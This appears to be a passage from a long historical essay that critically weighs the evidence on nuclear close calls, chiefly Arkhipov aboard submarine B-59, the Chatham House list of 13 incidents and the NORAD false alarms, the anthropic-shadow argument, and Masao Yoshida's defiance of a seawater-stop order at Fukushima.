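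Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded one of B-59's torpedo units, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator, also left accounts, which the historian Serhii Plokhy used in his book *Nuclear Folly*. Peace News reports in a summary of the book that both men, like Orlov, remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared and then agreeing to surface. A second crisis followed on the surface. According to Leonenko, Savitsky had already climbed down and ordered the torpedo readied against the destroyer USS Cony when the signals officer, following him down, got stuck with his searchlight. Arkhipov was therefore still on the tower when Cony's captain had a signaller flash an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Arkhipov shouted down to Savitsky to stop.

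In both versions, the signals officer gets stuck by chance. In Ketov's version this delays Savitsky, and in Leonenko's it keeps Arkhipov where he can see the signal. If the officer had moved a little faster on the stairs, Arkhipov might have been just as sensible without affecting the outcome.

| Person | Position | What he was placed to witness | What ended the crisis, in his account |
|---|---|---|---|
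| Orlov | Head of radio interception on B-59 | Events below, but not on the tower | Savitsky mastered himself, then consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Leonenko | Torpedo-unit commander on B-59 | Events below, but not on the tower | Arkhipov saw the apology and shouted down |
| Ketov | Captain of B-4 | Nothing, since he was on another submarine | Arkhipov called Savitsky back from the stairway |
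| Arkhipov | Chief of staff of the brigade, on B-59 | The scene on the tower | Savitsky's eyes recovered and the aircraft proved to be firing past |

Arkhipov gave his only known public account at a conference in Moscow in 1997. By then Savitsky had died, and Arkhipov was the only eyewitness to what had happened on the tower. He never mentions his own role in the talk, which is available in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He says that the searchlights blinded the men on the bridge and that Savitsky "physically could not give any orders". When Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov adds that if Savitsky had instinctively ordered a dive, nobody underwater would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

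He had reasons to leave things out. He opened the talk by attacking a 1995 newspaper article that had used interviews with Orlov to disclose the incident, and he called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The National Security Archive reads the talk as implicit confirmation of the surface version. That is plausible, because it would be odd to dwell on an imaginary dive unless it had nearly happened. The talk supports the claim that the danger was real, but it contains no evidence that Arkhipov averted it.

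Whether anyone fired at B-59 is also uncertain. Arkhipov spoke of more than 300 shells. Drent finds this hard to believe because the Tracker aircraft overhead carried no machine guns and their crews later reported no firing. But Leonenko's account involves a different type of aircraft, a Neptune. Gary Slaughter, the signaller on Cony, remembered it dropping incendiary devices, which made blinding flashes, to trigger its cameras. Men who had just surfaced in the dark could have mistaken the flashes for gunfire.

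No known Soviet document from the time describes the incident. In December 1962 the submarine commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow, probably in Arkhipov's words, that doesn't mention a crisis on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, but the report would look the same if there had been little to tell. The historian Sergey Radchenko, who assessed the crisis in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), has pointed out that the case for Arkhipov's role depends on oral testimony and that documents the Russian Defence Ministry declassified in 2022 do not mention the incident. This omission is only weak evidence against it, because the newly released papers number just over 30 and mostly concern the planning and conduct of the missile and troop deployment, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*.

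Savitsky's order to ready the torpedo is the better supported part of the story, because three men who were on board remembered it. But Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order. Ketov, one of those commanders, was telling the story himself ten years later. He may have learned more by then, stopped protecting a dead colleague, or picked up a version that had become famous. The evidence that Arkhipov talked Savitsky out of the order is thinner, because the men who describe the exchange on the tower did not see it.

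The National Security Archive now describes Arkhipov's role more cautiously than Blanton did in Havana. In 2022 it wrote that Arkhipov "helped Captain Savitsky avoid" a potentially catastrophic decision, and it complained of sensationalist accounts. Blanton himself was more careful within three weeks of the conference, in a document collection he edited with William Burr. The collection calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order controversial and attributes the peaceful outcome to "cool heads, professionalism, and some amount of luck" on both sides.

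### Whether Arkhipov disobeyed anyone

A story counts as a deviation only if a subordinate departs from an order or a rule. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade and held the same rank as Savitsky. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) calls him Savitsky's equal, and Drent describes the two as sharing command. Peace News wrongly makes Arkhipov the commander of the whole flotilla, but the brigade's commander was Vasili Agafonov. If Arkhipov had been the commander, the story would be about a superior overruling a junior.

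No one orders Arkhipov to fire the torpedo or help fire it in any of the witnesses' accounts. In Orlov's text, the captain asks for Arkhipov's opinion. In the versions set on the surface, Arkhipov tells the captain about a signal the captain has not seen. Giving advice and passing on information are ordinary duties of a staff officer. His judgement is also less of a gamble in the surface versions than in the popular story, because he could see what the Americans were doing.

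The word "refused" comes from the claim that three officers had to consent to a launch. An early source is Sullivan's Washington Post report from the Havana conference, *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, which attributes the rule and a two-to-one vote to Orlov. Orlov's written account, published the same year, contains neither. Savranskaya has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch. National Geographic introduces the rule as "the way it's usually told", but the Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Averted* presents it as fact. In some versions the rule applied to every submarine, and in others B-59 needed a third officer's consent only because Arkhipov was aboard. None of these writers quotes a document for the rule.

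There is more evidence about other rules, though it is not consistent:

- The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed 17 submarine officers, wrote that only a special order from the Minister of Defence could release the nuclear torpedoes. Drent notes that one captain's sealed instructions matched this, according to *October Fury*, a book by Peter Huchthausen, who served on one of the American destroyers.
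- The National Security Archive's 2012 posting describes oral instructions to the captains to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.
- Arkhipov quoted a written instruction that allowed conventional weapons on the order of the navy's commander-in-chief or in response to an armed attack.

A three-officer rule could have existed alongside any of these, as a check on carrying out a release order. If it did, Arkhipov was entitled to refuse, and doing so was no more disobedient than a juror's vote to acquit. If Mozgovoi was right about the Minister of Defence, Savitsky came close to deviating from his orders, and Arkhipov was holding him to them.

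B-59 departed most clearly from orders that night by surfacing, since Moscow had told the submarines on 23 October to stay hidden. But it had almost no battery power left, and two other captains surfaced within the next four days for similar reasons.

### What had to follow from Savitsky's order

Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war only if, without him, Savitsky would have persisted, his order would have reached the torpedo crew, the crew would have armed and fired the weapon, and the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons.

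The witnesses disagree about whether anyone had to stop Savitsky. Orlov says he recovered his temper before consulting anyone, and Arkhipov says he saw for himself that the aircraft was not attacking. Only in Ketov's and Leonenko's accounts did someone have to call him back. Their case is strongest if he was seconds from diving, since nobody aboard could have read a signal lamp once the submarine was underwater.

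They also disagree about how far the order went. Ketov says it never reached the torpedo officer. Orlov says Savitsky gave it to him in person, during the earlier outburst underwater. In Peace News's version, the crew closed the torpedo tube doors after the Americans apologised, so some preparations must have begun.

The best evidence of what B-59's crew would have done comes from B-130, another submarine in the group. Burr and Blanton retell an incident from Huchthausen's book in which B-130's captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one. The officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo warned him that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters. It is unclear whether he meant that arming it was forbidden or physically impossible. The torpedo would probably have worked, since one of the four submarines had fired a live nuclear torpedo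 in a test a year earlier.

In the Arms Control Association's version, the captain wanted to hit an aircraft carrier. Drent puts the carrier USS Randolph thirteen miles from B-59 during the hunt and the torpedo's range at 19 kilometres, so the carrier was slightly out of range. Cony was close, but a nuclear explosion there could have destroyed B-59 too. Shumkov said afterwards that he had never meant to fire because "we would go up with it if we did". Savitsky's shout suggests that the risk to his own submarine might not have stopped him.

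There are only opinions about how the United States would have responded. Burr and Blanton write that it would have made a "nuclear counter-response", but the source in their note is a telephone interview with one retired admiral. American carriers did have nuclear depth charges on board. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary, said in Havana that an attack on a US ship could easily have escalated into a full nuclear exchange. But Kennedy turned down his military chiefs' recommendation to bomb and invade Cuba, even though the Soviets had shot down an American reconnaissance plane that same day. A nuclear explosion among American destroyers would have been much harder to leave unanswered. It would also have come as a complete surprise because, as Blanton said in the Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*, the military "did not have a clue" about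 the weapon.

If each of the four steps had even odds once the previous one had happened, the counterfactual share would be 1 in 16. These odds are invented, and the true figure could be far lower or several times higher. A requirement that Soviet leaders wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating may have protected the world in 1983. These accounts describe no similar requirement on B-59, where a captain who believed he was under attack had the weapon in a tube a few compartments away.

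### The three submarines without Arkhipov

The other submarines in the group carried the same type of nuclear torpedo, suffered the same heat and had the same trouble contacting Moscow, so they offer the closest comparison for what happened without Arkhipov aboard.

| Submarine | Captain | What the Americans did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59 | Savitsky | Forced it to surface on 27 October | Slipped away on 29 October |
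| B-130 | Shumkov | Hunted it for more than 14 hours, until it surfaced on 30 October | Broke down and went home under tow |
| B-36 | Aleksei Dubivko | Held it underwater for 35 hours, until it surfaced on 31 October | Escaped |
| B-4 | Ketov | Searched for it from the air | Never had to surface in front of American ships |

None of them fired. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 describes an American torpedo attack on B-36 that missed. If Dubivko believed this at the time, he had better grounds than Savitsky for thinking that a war had started, and he still did not use his weapon. As B-130 surfaced, a sailor on the destroyer USS Blandy trained a gun on it, and Shumkov prepared to fire torpedoes.

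Three submarines are too few to prove much, however. If a hunted submarine without Arkhipov had a 1 in 5 chance of firing its nuclear torpedo, all three would still hold fire about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The risk would have to be above 63% for the chance of three peaceful outcomes to fall below 1 in 20. Excluding B-4, which never faced destroyers on the surface, raises that threshold to 78%. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that a captain in Savitsky's position was almost certain to fire unless restrained, but it is compatible with a danger high enough to make Arkhipov's presence very valuable.

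The conditions also differed. B-59 surfaced on the worst day of the crisis, while B-130 and B-36 surfaced after Khrushchev had agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. By 30 October one American ship tracking B-36 was no longer using the explosive signals, because its crew considered them part of a blockade that had been lifted. The other submarines may also have had a restraining influence aboard, since the brigade's staff officers had spread out among all four. The captains shared training and instructions, so their three decisions are not independent evidence. Two more Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes during the crisis, B-75 in the Atlantic and B-88 near Hawaii, but they add little evidence because American destroyers did not corner them.

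The comparison does show that B-59's captain was not the only one who had the nuclear torpedo in mind. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that the conditions might more than once have led commanders to consider using it. On B-130, the special weapon officer did roughly what the popular story credits Arkhipov with, by telling his captain that he lacked the authority to arm it. Huchthausen's book is a shaky source for this, since Drent finds a lot of imagined dialogue in it. The captain, Shumkov, also said that he had only wanted to impress the political officer. But if the incident happened, the special weapon officer was enforcing a rule against a captain who seemed ready to break it. The officer, whom Burr and Blanton do not name, then fainted.

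## How many nuclear close calls turned on one person

The Petrov and Arkhipov incidents belong to a longer record of occasions when somebody came close to using nuclear weapons, and several researchers have compiled lists of them. On one well-known list of 13 cases, a subordinate's deviation decided the result in at most four, and all four are doubtful.

Lists of nuclear close calls include only incidents that did not end in a nuclear explosion. *Nuclear close calls*, a copy of Wikipedia's list, defines a close call as an incident that might have led to at least one nuclear explosion but did not.

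### The choice of cases

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues for the London policy institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases between the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001–02. They looked for occasions when someone considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of a misjudgement or misperception. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, mainly because the study was about human factors such as prudent judgement, and both sides in Berlin seem to have escalated as a deliberate hedge.

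Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, have averted disaster several times. But researchers who pick cases in order to study human judgement will find plenty of it in them, so the list is a poor guide to how often dangerous moments depend on one person's judgement rather than on a radar or a rule. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that their cases may be only the visible part of "a much larger iceberg".

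### What ended the danger

The table sorts the 13 cases by what seems to have stopped the escalation. Some could go in more than one row.

| What stopped it | Cases | Number | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's choice | British bombers on alert (1962); Arab–Israeli war (1973); Kargil conflict (1999); India–Pakistan standoff (2001–02) | 4 | Britain may not have been close to using its weapons |
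| A second sensor | NORAD training data (1979); NORAD computer chip (1980) | 2 | Officers still had to consult the sensor |
| A procedure | Norwegian research rocket (1995) | 1 | The alarm may never have reached the president in time to matter |
| A subordinate's deviation | Submarine B-59 (1962); Penkovsky's warning (1962); Petrov's alarm (1983); Able Archer exercise (1983) | 4 | See below |
| Something else | American spy plane over Siberia (1962); Soviet coup (1991) | 2 | Nobody ordered a nuclear launch in either case |

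The leaders' choices are the easiest to identify. In 1973 Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. In 1999 President Clinton persuaded Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw his forces from the Kargil region of Kashmir.

The rocket case looks less dramatic now than when the study came out. In the usual version, Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket for an American missile, and President Yeltsin followed its path with his nuclear briefcase in front of him until it was clear the rocket would miss Russia. Podvig found no disinterested, knowledgeable source who confirmed that anyone had activated the briefcase terminals that day, and cited some evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day.

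Of the four possible deviations, two are those of Petrov and Arkhipov, and it is unclear whether either man broke a rule. The other two relate to Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, told the West how worried Moscow was. He was certainly disloyal to his service, but Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet General Staff officer, later said that his headquarters never had a war scare. Soviet intelligence analysts may have kept alarming reports from the leadership, but nobody knows who they were or whether they did it on purpose.

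The clearest deviation on the list involved a warning code given to Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States. Two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each, meant that a Soviet attack was imminent. The calls came in November 1962, after Penkovsky's arrest. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence's Moscow station, was supposed to inform London and Washington, but he told nobody because he guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and broken the code.

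Unlike most such stories, this one includes someone in the same position who complied. Penkovsky's CIA handler also received the calls and reported them. His superiors made further checks, and as a result the Soviet Union caught and expelled an American diplomat. If Cowell had reported the calls too, the warning might have looked a little stronger, but both reports would have rested on the same evidence. The chance that his report would have led to nuclear war was probably close to zero.

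None of the 13 cases qualifies under a strict count, which requires a clear breach of the rules and good evidence that the breach prevented nuclear use. A generous count includes four, or 31%.

In the same cases, subordinates may also have increased the danger by disobeying or acting on their own. Sharif said he learned from Clinton that his own army had moved nuclear warheads during the Kargil conflict, and he blamed General Pervez Musharraf. Musharraf maintained that Sharif had known all about the incursion into Kargil. If Sharif was right about the warheads, a subordinate acting without authority brought India and Pakistan closer to nuclear war.

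On 27 October 1962 Charles Maultsby, an American spy plane pilot, lost his way near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Two American interceptors carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to escort him home. Only the president could authorise the missiles' use, but each interceptor pilot was alone in the cockpit and could physically have fired, so the only safeguard was the pilots' obedience.

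### The NORAD alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, reported a large Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated such an attack. *False Alarm*, a memorandum for President Carter, explains that the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The false warning therefore reached several headquarters before anyone had assessed it.

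The tape had corrupted the computer displays but not the sensor data. NORAD's staff established that the alarm was false by checking the Air Force's early-warning radars, which showed no missiles. Senator Charles Percy, who was visiting the headquarters, later recalled that panic broke out and that the staff took about six minutes to find the error. No account of the alarm credits anyone with breaking a rule.

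Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of an attack, and again the other warning systems detected nothing. Almost the same data appeared on 6 June. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), staff this time contained the problem without the high-level conference call that the earlier alarm had triggered, although some bomber crews still started their engines.

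The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 led to alert measures in American nuclear forces, which the Soviet Union might have noticed. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about handling false alerts, which he said were not rare. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the world could apparently be on the brink without the president knowing. Lewis and colleagues consider it dangerous that the alarm didn't reach Carter, but this also suggests that the checks worked early enough that nobody needed a decision from him.

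The defence secretary told Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. So the procedure also depended on human judgement, but unlike in the popular version of Petrov's story, that judgement was part of the rules.

Even these alarms have produced a story about one person. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning about some 250 Soviet missiles. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) links the call to the November alarm. The Chatham House study first dates it to 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better, but later moves it to 1979 and suggests that Brzezinski may have prevented escalation by waiting a minute before telling Carter. By the study's own account of the night, however,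 he still had a minute left before he was due to inform the president when another call reported that no other system had detected missiles, so he had not departed from procedure.

Lists of close calls leave out most false alarms. In March 1978, Brzezinski told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven since the United States switched on its early-warning radars in 1960. In each case, NORAD's commander had rated confidence in the attack as "no". None of the seven is among the 13 cases, and adding them would cut the generous estimate for subordinates' deviations from 31% to 20%. There were other false alarms, such as the false report of a submarine missile off Oregon described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. Most of these alarms were less serious than the listed cases, but any estimate of how often a false alarm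 requires one person to step in should include them.

### Prudence and luck

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais rejects the idea that luck prevented nuclear war. In *On the brink*, Tertrais (2017) examined at least 37 episodes that people had described as dangerous, 12 of them technical incidents, and judged that their closeness to nuclear use ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful. His list is almost three times as long as the Chatham House one, but it has a similar filter, because it includes only episodes that somebody had alleged were dangerous.

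Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study, thinks scholars and officials underrate luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and that people have failed to learn from past crises. According to the Chatham House study, one way this happens is that people tend to remember a near miss as an occasion when nothing happened, so an institution that narrowly escaped disaster may conclude that its controls are sound.

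Tertrais's evidence is about how people behaved, while Pelopidas asks whether anyone had the outcome under control. Both can be right about the same event. Petrov may have acted prudently, and the world may also have been lucky that he was on duty, since he commanded only two shifts a month. Suppose that nine in ten officers would reject a convincing false alarm. The chance that 20 in a row would do so is only 12%. A historian of a world that survived all 20 alarms would find good judgement every time, even though its survival also took a lot of luck.

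That calculation assumes that nobody and nothing else would catch the officer's mistake. If a second radar or a cautious general would catch nearly every mistake, the world would usually survive a run of 20 alarms, and its survival wouldn't require much luck. The dispute therefore depends on how many other people in the same post would have made the same decision, and on what would have happened if they hadn't. Tertrais and Pelopidas would need to estimate both for each case.

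There is a little evidence on how often officers disregard a false alert. When about thirty Soviet command centres received a mistaken alert order in the 1970s, all but one disregarded it. Even if each officer had a 29 in 30 chance of deciding correctly, the chance of 20 correct decisions in a row would be only about 51%, so the safeguards behind the officer would still matter a lot. Podvig suggests that Soviet operators were sceptical because they knew their equipment was unreliable and expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis. They shared this scepticism for known reasons, so it was not a matter of luck like who happened to be on duty. But nobody had designed it as a safeguard, and it might weaken if the equipment improved or a real crisis was under way.

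The two sides also use "close" differently. Lewis and colleagues define risk as probability combined with consequences, while Tertrais measures distance from nuclear use. An incident can therefore be very far from nuclear use and still pose an unacceptable risk. Sergey Radchenko points out in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the "brink" has no objective measure. If Gavin (2020) is right in *How Dangerous?* that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war, at least nine of the 13 cases were not close in any strong sense.

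### Why the famous names are Soviet

Four of the 13 cases involve the United States and six involve the Soviet Union or Russia, with the Able Archer exercise counted for both. None involve France, China or North Korea. Lewis and colleagues warn against treating this absence of cases as evidence of a good safety record, and note that Britain and the United States attract more scrutiny because they release more information.

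Cunliffe (2022), a scholar of international relations, observes that Petrov and Arkhipov are the only people below the rank of political leader whom the public commonly credits by name with preventing a nuclear war. One reason he gives is that the Soviet collapse opened secret archives, whereas nothing has exposed the American state's secrets in the same way. There may be American equivalents whose names are still classified.

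The archives explain less than this suggests, because both men's stories come mostly from memories rather than documents. Memoranda and investigations recorded the American alarms. This difference may make the American alarms look like successes of procedure and the Soviet ones like acts of individual courage, because memoranda describe what the system did, while interviewers ask what the man was thinking.

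Cunliffe's other explanation is that Western liberals like stories about a lone officer who follows his conscience inside a totalitarian system. Cunliffe thinks Petrov and Arkhipov were part of a military system that worked as intended, which he considers a less comforting account. He has no direct evidence for his explanation of the stories' appeal. Cowell's obscurity fits it, since he broke a rule more clearly than either Soviet officer and worked for a democracy. A simpler explanation for his obscurity is that his colleague's report led to nothing worse than an expulsion.

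Historians also have reasons to emphasise the danger. Radchenko writes that careful study of the Cuban crisis usually produces vague conclusions, while the public wants drama and lessons. Emphasising the danger also feels responsible, since nobody will later blame a historian for warning too much. The title of Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), a shorter list for general readers, leaves out the doubts in the original study.

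### The anthropic shadow

If any of these incidents had led to a war that killed everyone, nobody would be alive to compile lists of them. This observation selection effect also biases the record, and no archive can correct for it.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out a consequence in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), a paper mainly about natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the probability that it leaves no observers if it does. Then:

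share of surviving observers with a catastrophe in their past = P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ)

If 1,000 worlds each have a 50% chance of nuclear war, and a war has a 90% chance of killing everyone, then war breaks out in 500 worlds and leaves no survivors in 450. Those 450 worlds are the "shadow", because they have no historians to record the war. Historians exist in the other 550 worlds, and only 9% of those have a nuclear war in their past. Historians who used that frequency to measure the danger would put it at 9% instead of 50%.

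The effect is large only if the catastrophe kills almost everyone. With Q at 10% instead of 90%, historians in 47% of the surviving worlds find a war, which is close to the true risk. Lewis and colleagues cite an estimate that famine after a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Even if all of them died, billions would survive. The argument therefore applies much less to nuclear war than to an asteroid that sterilises the planet.

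Teruji Thomas raises a deeper objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which denies that the shadow creates a bias comparable to survivorship bias. Suppose many worlds each face four false alarms, and a single wrong decision kills everyone. If officers are right 99% of the time, 96% of worlds survive. If they are right half the time, about 6% do. Survivors in both cases find the same record of four correct decisions, but that record is still evidence of reliability because worlds with reliable officers are much more likely to survive. Someone who started with even odds between the two possibilities should, after surviving, be about 94% confident that the officers are reliable.

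Humanity's survival is evidence about how reliable officers are, even though nobody could have observed their own extinction. A defender of the anthropic shadow can argue that, because of this, being alive is not evidence of anything, but that argument is weak for nuclear history. A person born in 1940 was alive before the Cuban missile crisis and could have predicted, on each theory of how reliable officers are, the chance of still being alive in 1990. That person's survival is evidence about the officers, much as surviving an operation is evidence about the surgeon. Later generations can use the same evidence.

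Survival does not show which safeguard prevented nuclear war. Good radars, patient leaders, a rule against firing before any weapon has exploded, and officers who know when to disobey would each make war unlikely, so survival supports all of these explanations equally.

The anthropic shadow also cannot account for the absence of smaller disasters. If an officer had fired a single nuclear torpedo or missile against orders, most of humanity would probably have survived to read about it, and no such case is on record. This is some evidence that departures from orders in nuclear forces have rarely led to catastrophe, but it is weak evidence about people's judgement, because some of those forces also made an unauthorised launch physically difficult.

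## Masao Yoshida and the order to stop seawater at Fukushima

Masao Yoshida was in charge of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, when a tsunami knocked out its power and three of its reactors melted down. On the evening of 12 March, company headquarters told him to stop pumping seawater into one of them, Unit 1. He pretended to pass on the order and kept the pumps running. The evidence that he defied an instruction is much better than it is for Petrov or Arkhipov. Engineers have since estimated that obeying it would have kept between zero and a few cubic metres of water out of the reactor.

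Yoshida died of cancer in July 2013. *Homage to Yoshida Masao, the Man Who Saved Japan* (2013), by a writer who had interviewed him for a book, says that he "deserves to be called the man who saved Japan". It credits him and his team with preventing a catastrophe that might have made a third of the country uninhabitable. It praises his conduct throughout the crisis, but the scene in which he defies his superiors is about the order to stop the seawater.

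### The evening of 12 March

The times below come from *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* and *Examination into water injection by fire engines*, both by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

| Time | Event at Unit 1 |
|---|---|
| About 04:00 | A fire engine starts pumping in fresh water |
| About 12:00 | Yoshida orders preparations for seawater, and TEPCO's president approves |
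| 14:53 | The fresh water stops after about 80,000 litres |
| 15:36 | An explosion in the reactor building wrecks the new seawater hoses |
| About 18:05 | Staff on the video link hear that the industry minister has ordered seawater injection under the law |
| About 19:04 | Seawater injection starts |
| About 19:25 | Headquarters decides to suspend it, and Yoshida secretly continues |
| 21:45 | The fire engines stop, for just over two hours |

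The order to stop originated in the Prime Minister's Office, where TEPCO had sent a senior executive, Ichiro Takekuro, to explain the state of the plant. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), Prime Minister Naoto Kan wanted assurance that seawater would not restart a chain reaction (recriticality) in the damaged fuel. Takekuro concluded that the company should not continue the injection until it had convinced Kan. Headquarters agreed, partly because it feared losing the government's cooperation later. It expected to rule out recriticality and thought the pause would be short.

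The *Homage* gives a more heated version. Takekuro telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop at once, and Yoshida refused. Yoshida expected the same order from headquarters, so he took aside the foreman supervising the pumping and told him to ignore the order to stop that Yoshida would soon give during the teleconference. When headquarters called, the pumping continued as Yoshida had arranged.

The government approved the seawater later that evening, but neither of TEPCO's accounts of the suspension gives the time. If the approval came at about 20:05, obeying the order would have paused the pumping for 40 minutes. The fire engines stopped at 21:45 anyway, so obeying could have shortened this round of pumping by at most 2 hours and 20 minutes.

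### Whose decision it was

Yoshida may have had the authority to ignore headquarters. TEPCO states that the site superintendent was responsible for emergency measures, while headquarters was responsible for sending people, equipment and technical help. In practice, the station also asked headquarters to approve important decisions, and the president had approved the switch to seawater that afternoon. The industry minister had then ordered the injection. The message at 19:25 was that the prime minister had not yet approved it, which is weaker than a ban. TEPCO's timeline doesn't mention anyone withdrawing the minister's order, so on paper Yoshida could reasonably claim that he was following orders.

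However, he did not act as if he believed this. A manager who is sure of his authority does not need to stage an order for his superiors. TEPCO also describes the suspension as a joint decision by headquarters and the station after a consultation, so he seems to have agreed to it in front of the others. It is fairest to say that he refused an order he expected to have to obey, and that the company later concluded it should not have given that order.

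### How the water could miss the reactor

Crews could not pump water straight into the reactor from the fire engines, so they connected them to an inlet for firefighting water on the outside of the turbine building. The water then ran through the fire protection pipes into the make-up water system, which normally supplies tanks and machinery around the plant, and from there towards the reactor. Water could escape through any branch to other equipment that was open before the accident and that nobody had closed. TEPCO later identified such branches on the piping drawings and found water that had collected in the main condenser.

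In 2015 the company calculated how the flow might have divided. TEPCO's *Evaluation into the amounts of water injected to Unit 1* identifies ten possible side branches. Narrow pipes resist the flow so strongly that they carry very little, so most of the loss goes through an 8-inch pipe on the condenser side and a 4-inch pipe to a storage tank. In the model, every route starts from a single junction, and the flow along each one is:

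Q = √((P′ − P − h) ÷ C)

P′ is the pressure at the junction, P is the pressure at the far end of the route, h is the pressure needed to lift the water to the height of that end, and C measures the resistance of the pipe. P′ depends on the fire engine's pressure and on the losses along the way, which grow with the total flow. The model solves for the total flow at which the water leaving the junction equals the water arriving.

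Gas in the reactor pushed back against the incoming water, while the condenser and the tank were at atmospheric pressure. TEPCO assumed that the reactor vessel had already ruptured, so it treated the vessel as being at the same pressure as the containment around it. It also assumed that the fire engines pumped at a constant 1 megapascal (MPa), about ten times atmospheric pressure.

| Period | Assumed pressure in the vessel | Pumped per hour | Reached the vessel per hour | Share |
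|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fresh water, about 04:00 on 12 March | 0.65 MPa | 28.5 m³ | 6.3 m³ | 22% |
| Seawater, from 19:04 on 12 March | 0.50 MPa | 32.4 m³ | 10.8 m³ | 33% |
| Seawater, from the evening of 14 March | 0.07 MPa | 39.3 m³ | 18.9 m³ | 48% |

While Yoshida was defying headquarters, about a third of the water reached the vessel, roughly half went to the condenser, and the rest went to the tank.

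TEPCO warns that these figures are probably too high. For most periods, the calculated flow into the reactor is greater than the flow the company's earlier records show leaving the fire engines. The assumed pump pressure is also doubtful, because a reading at about 04:00 on 13 March was only 0.46 MPa. That is close to the pressure the model assumes inside the vessel, before allowing for friction or height. When the fire engines stopped early on 14 March, the containment pressure changed only gradually, although it should have changed faster if water had been boiling on hot fuel until then. TEPCO concludes that the true flow may have been smaller, and may even have been zero before the engines stopped. The pressure evidence comes from the day or so after Yoshida's decision, but the model gives the same flow for both periods.

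### Seven cubic metres or none

At 10.8 cubic metres an hour, a 40-minute pause would have kept 7.2 cubic metres of water out of the vessel. The longest possible pause, until 21:45, would have kept out about 25 cubic metres. If no water was reaching the vessel, a pause of any length would have made no difference to the reactor.

Seven cubic metres of seawater could have helped cool the fuel if it reached it. A day after shutdown, a reactor still produces very roughly 0.5% of its full heat, which for Unit 1 is about 7 megawatts. Boiling away 10.8 cubic metres of water an hour, the rate TEPCO calculated, absorbs about that much. The seawater could therefore have removed heat as fast as the fuel produced it, and a pause would have let 40 minutes of heat build up.

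But the seawater came too late to save the core. In TEPCO's simulation, the water level fell to the top of the fuel at about 18:10 on 11 March and to the bottom by 19:40, almost a day before headquarters gave its order. OECD NEA's *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* compared simulations by several countries and reports that all are consistent with a total meltdown in Unit 1 and a breach of the vessel. Water arriving on the evening of 12 March could at best have cooled what was left and slowed the damage to the concrete underneath.

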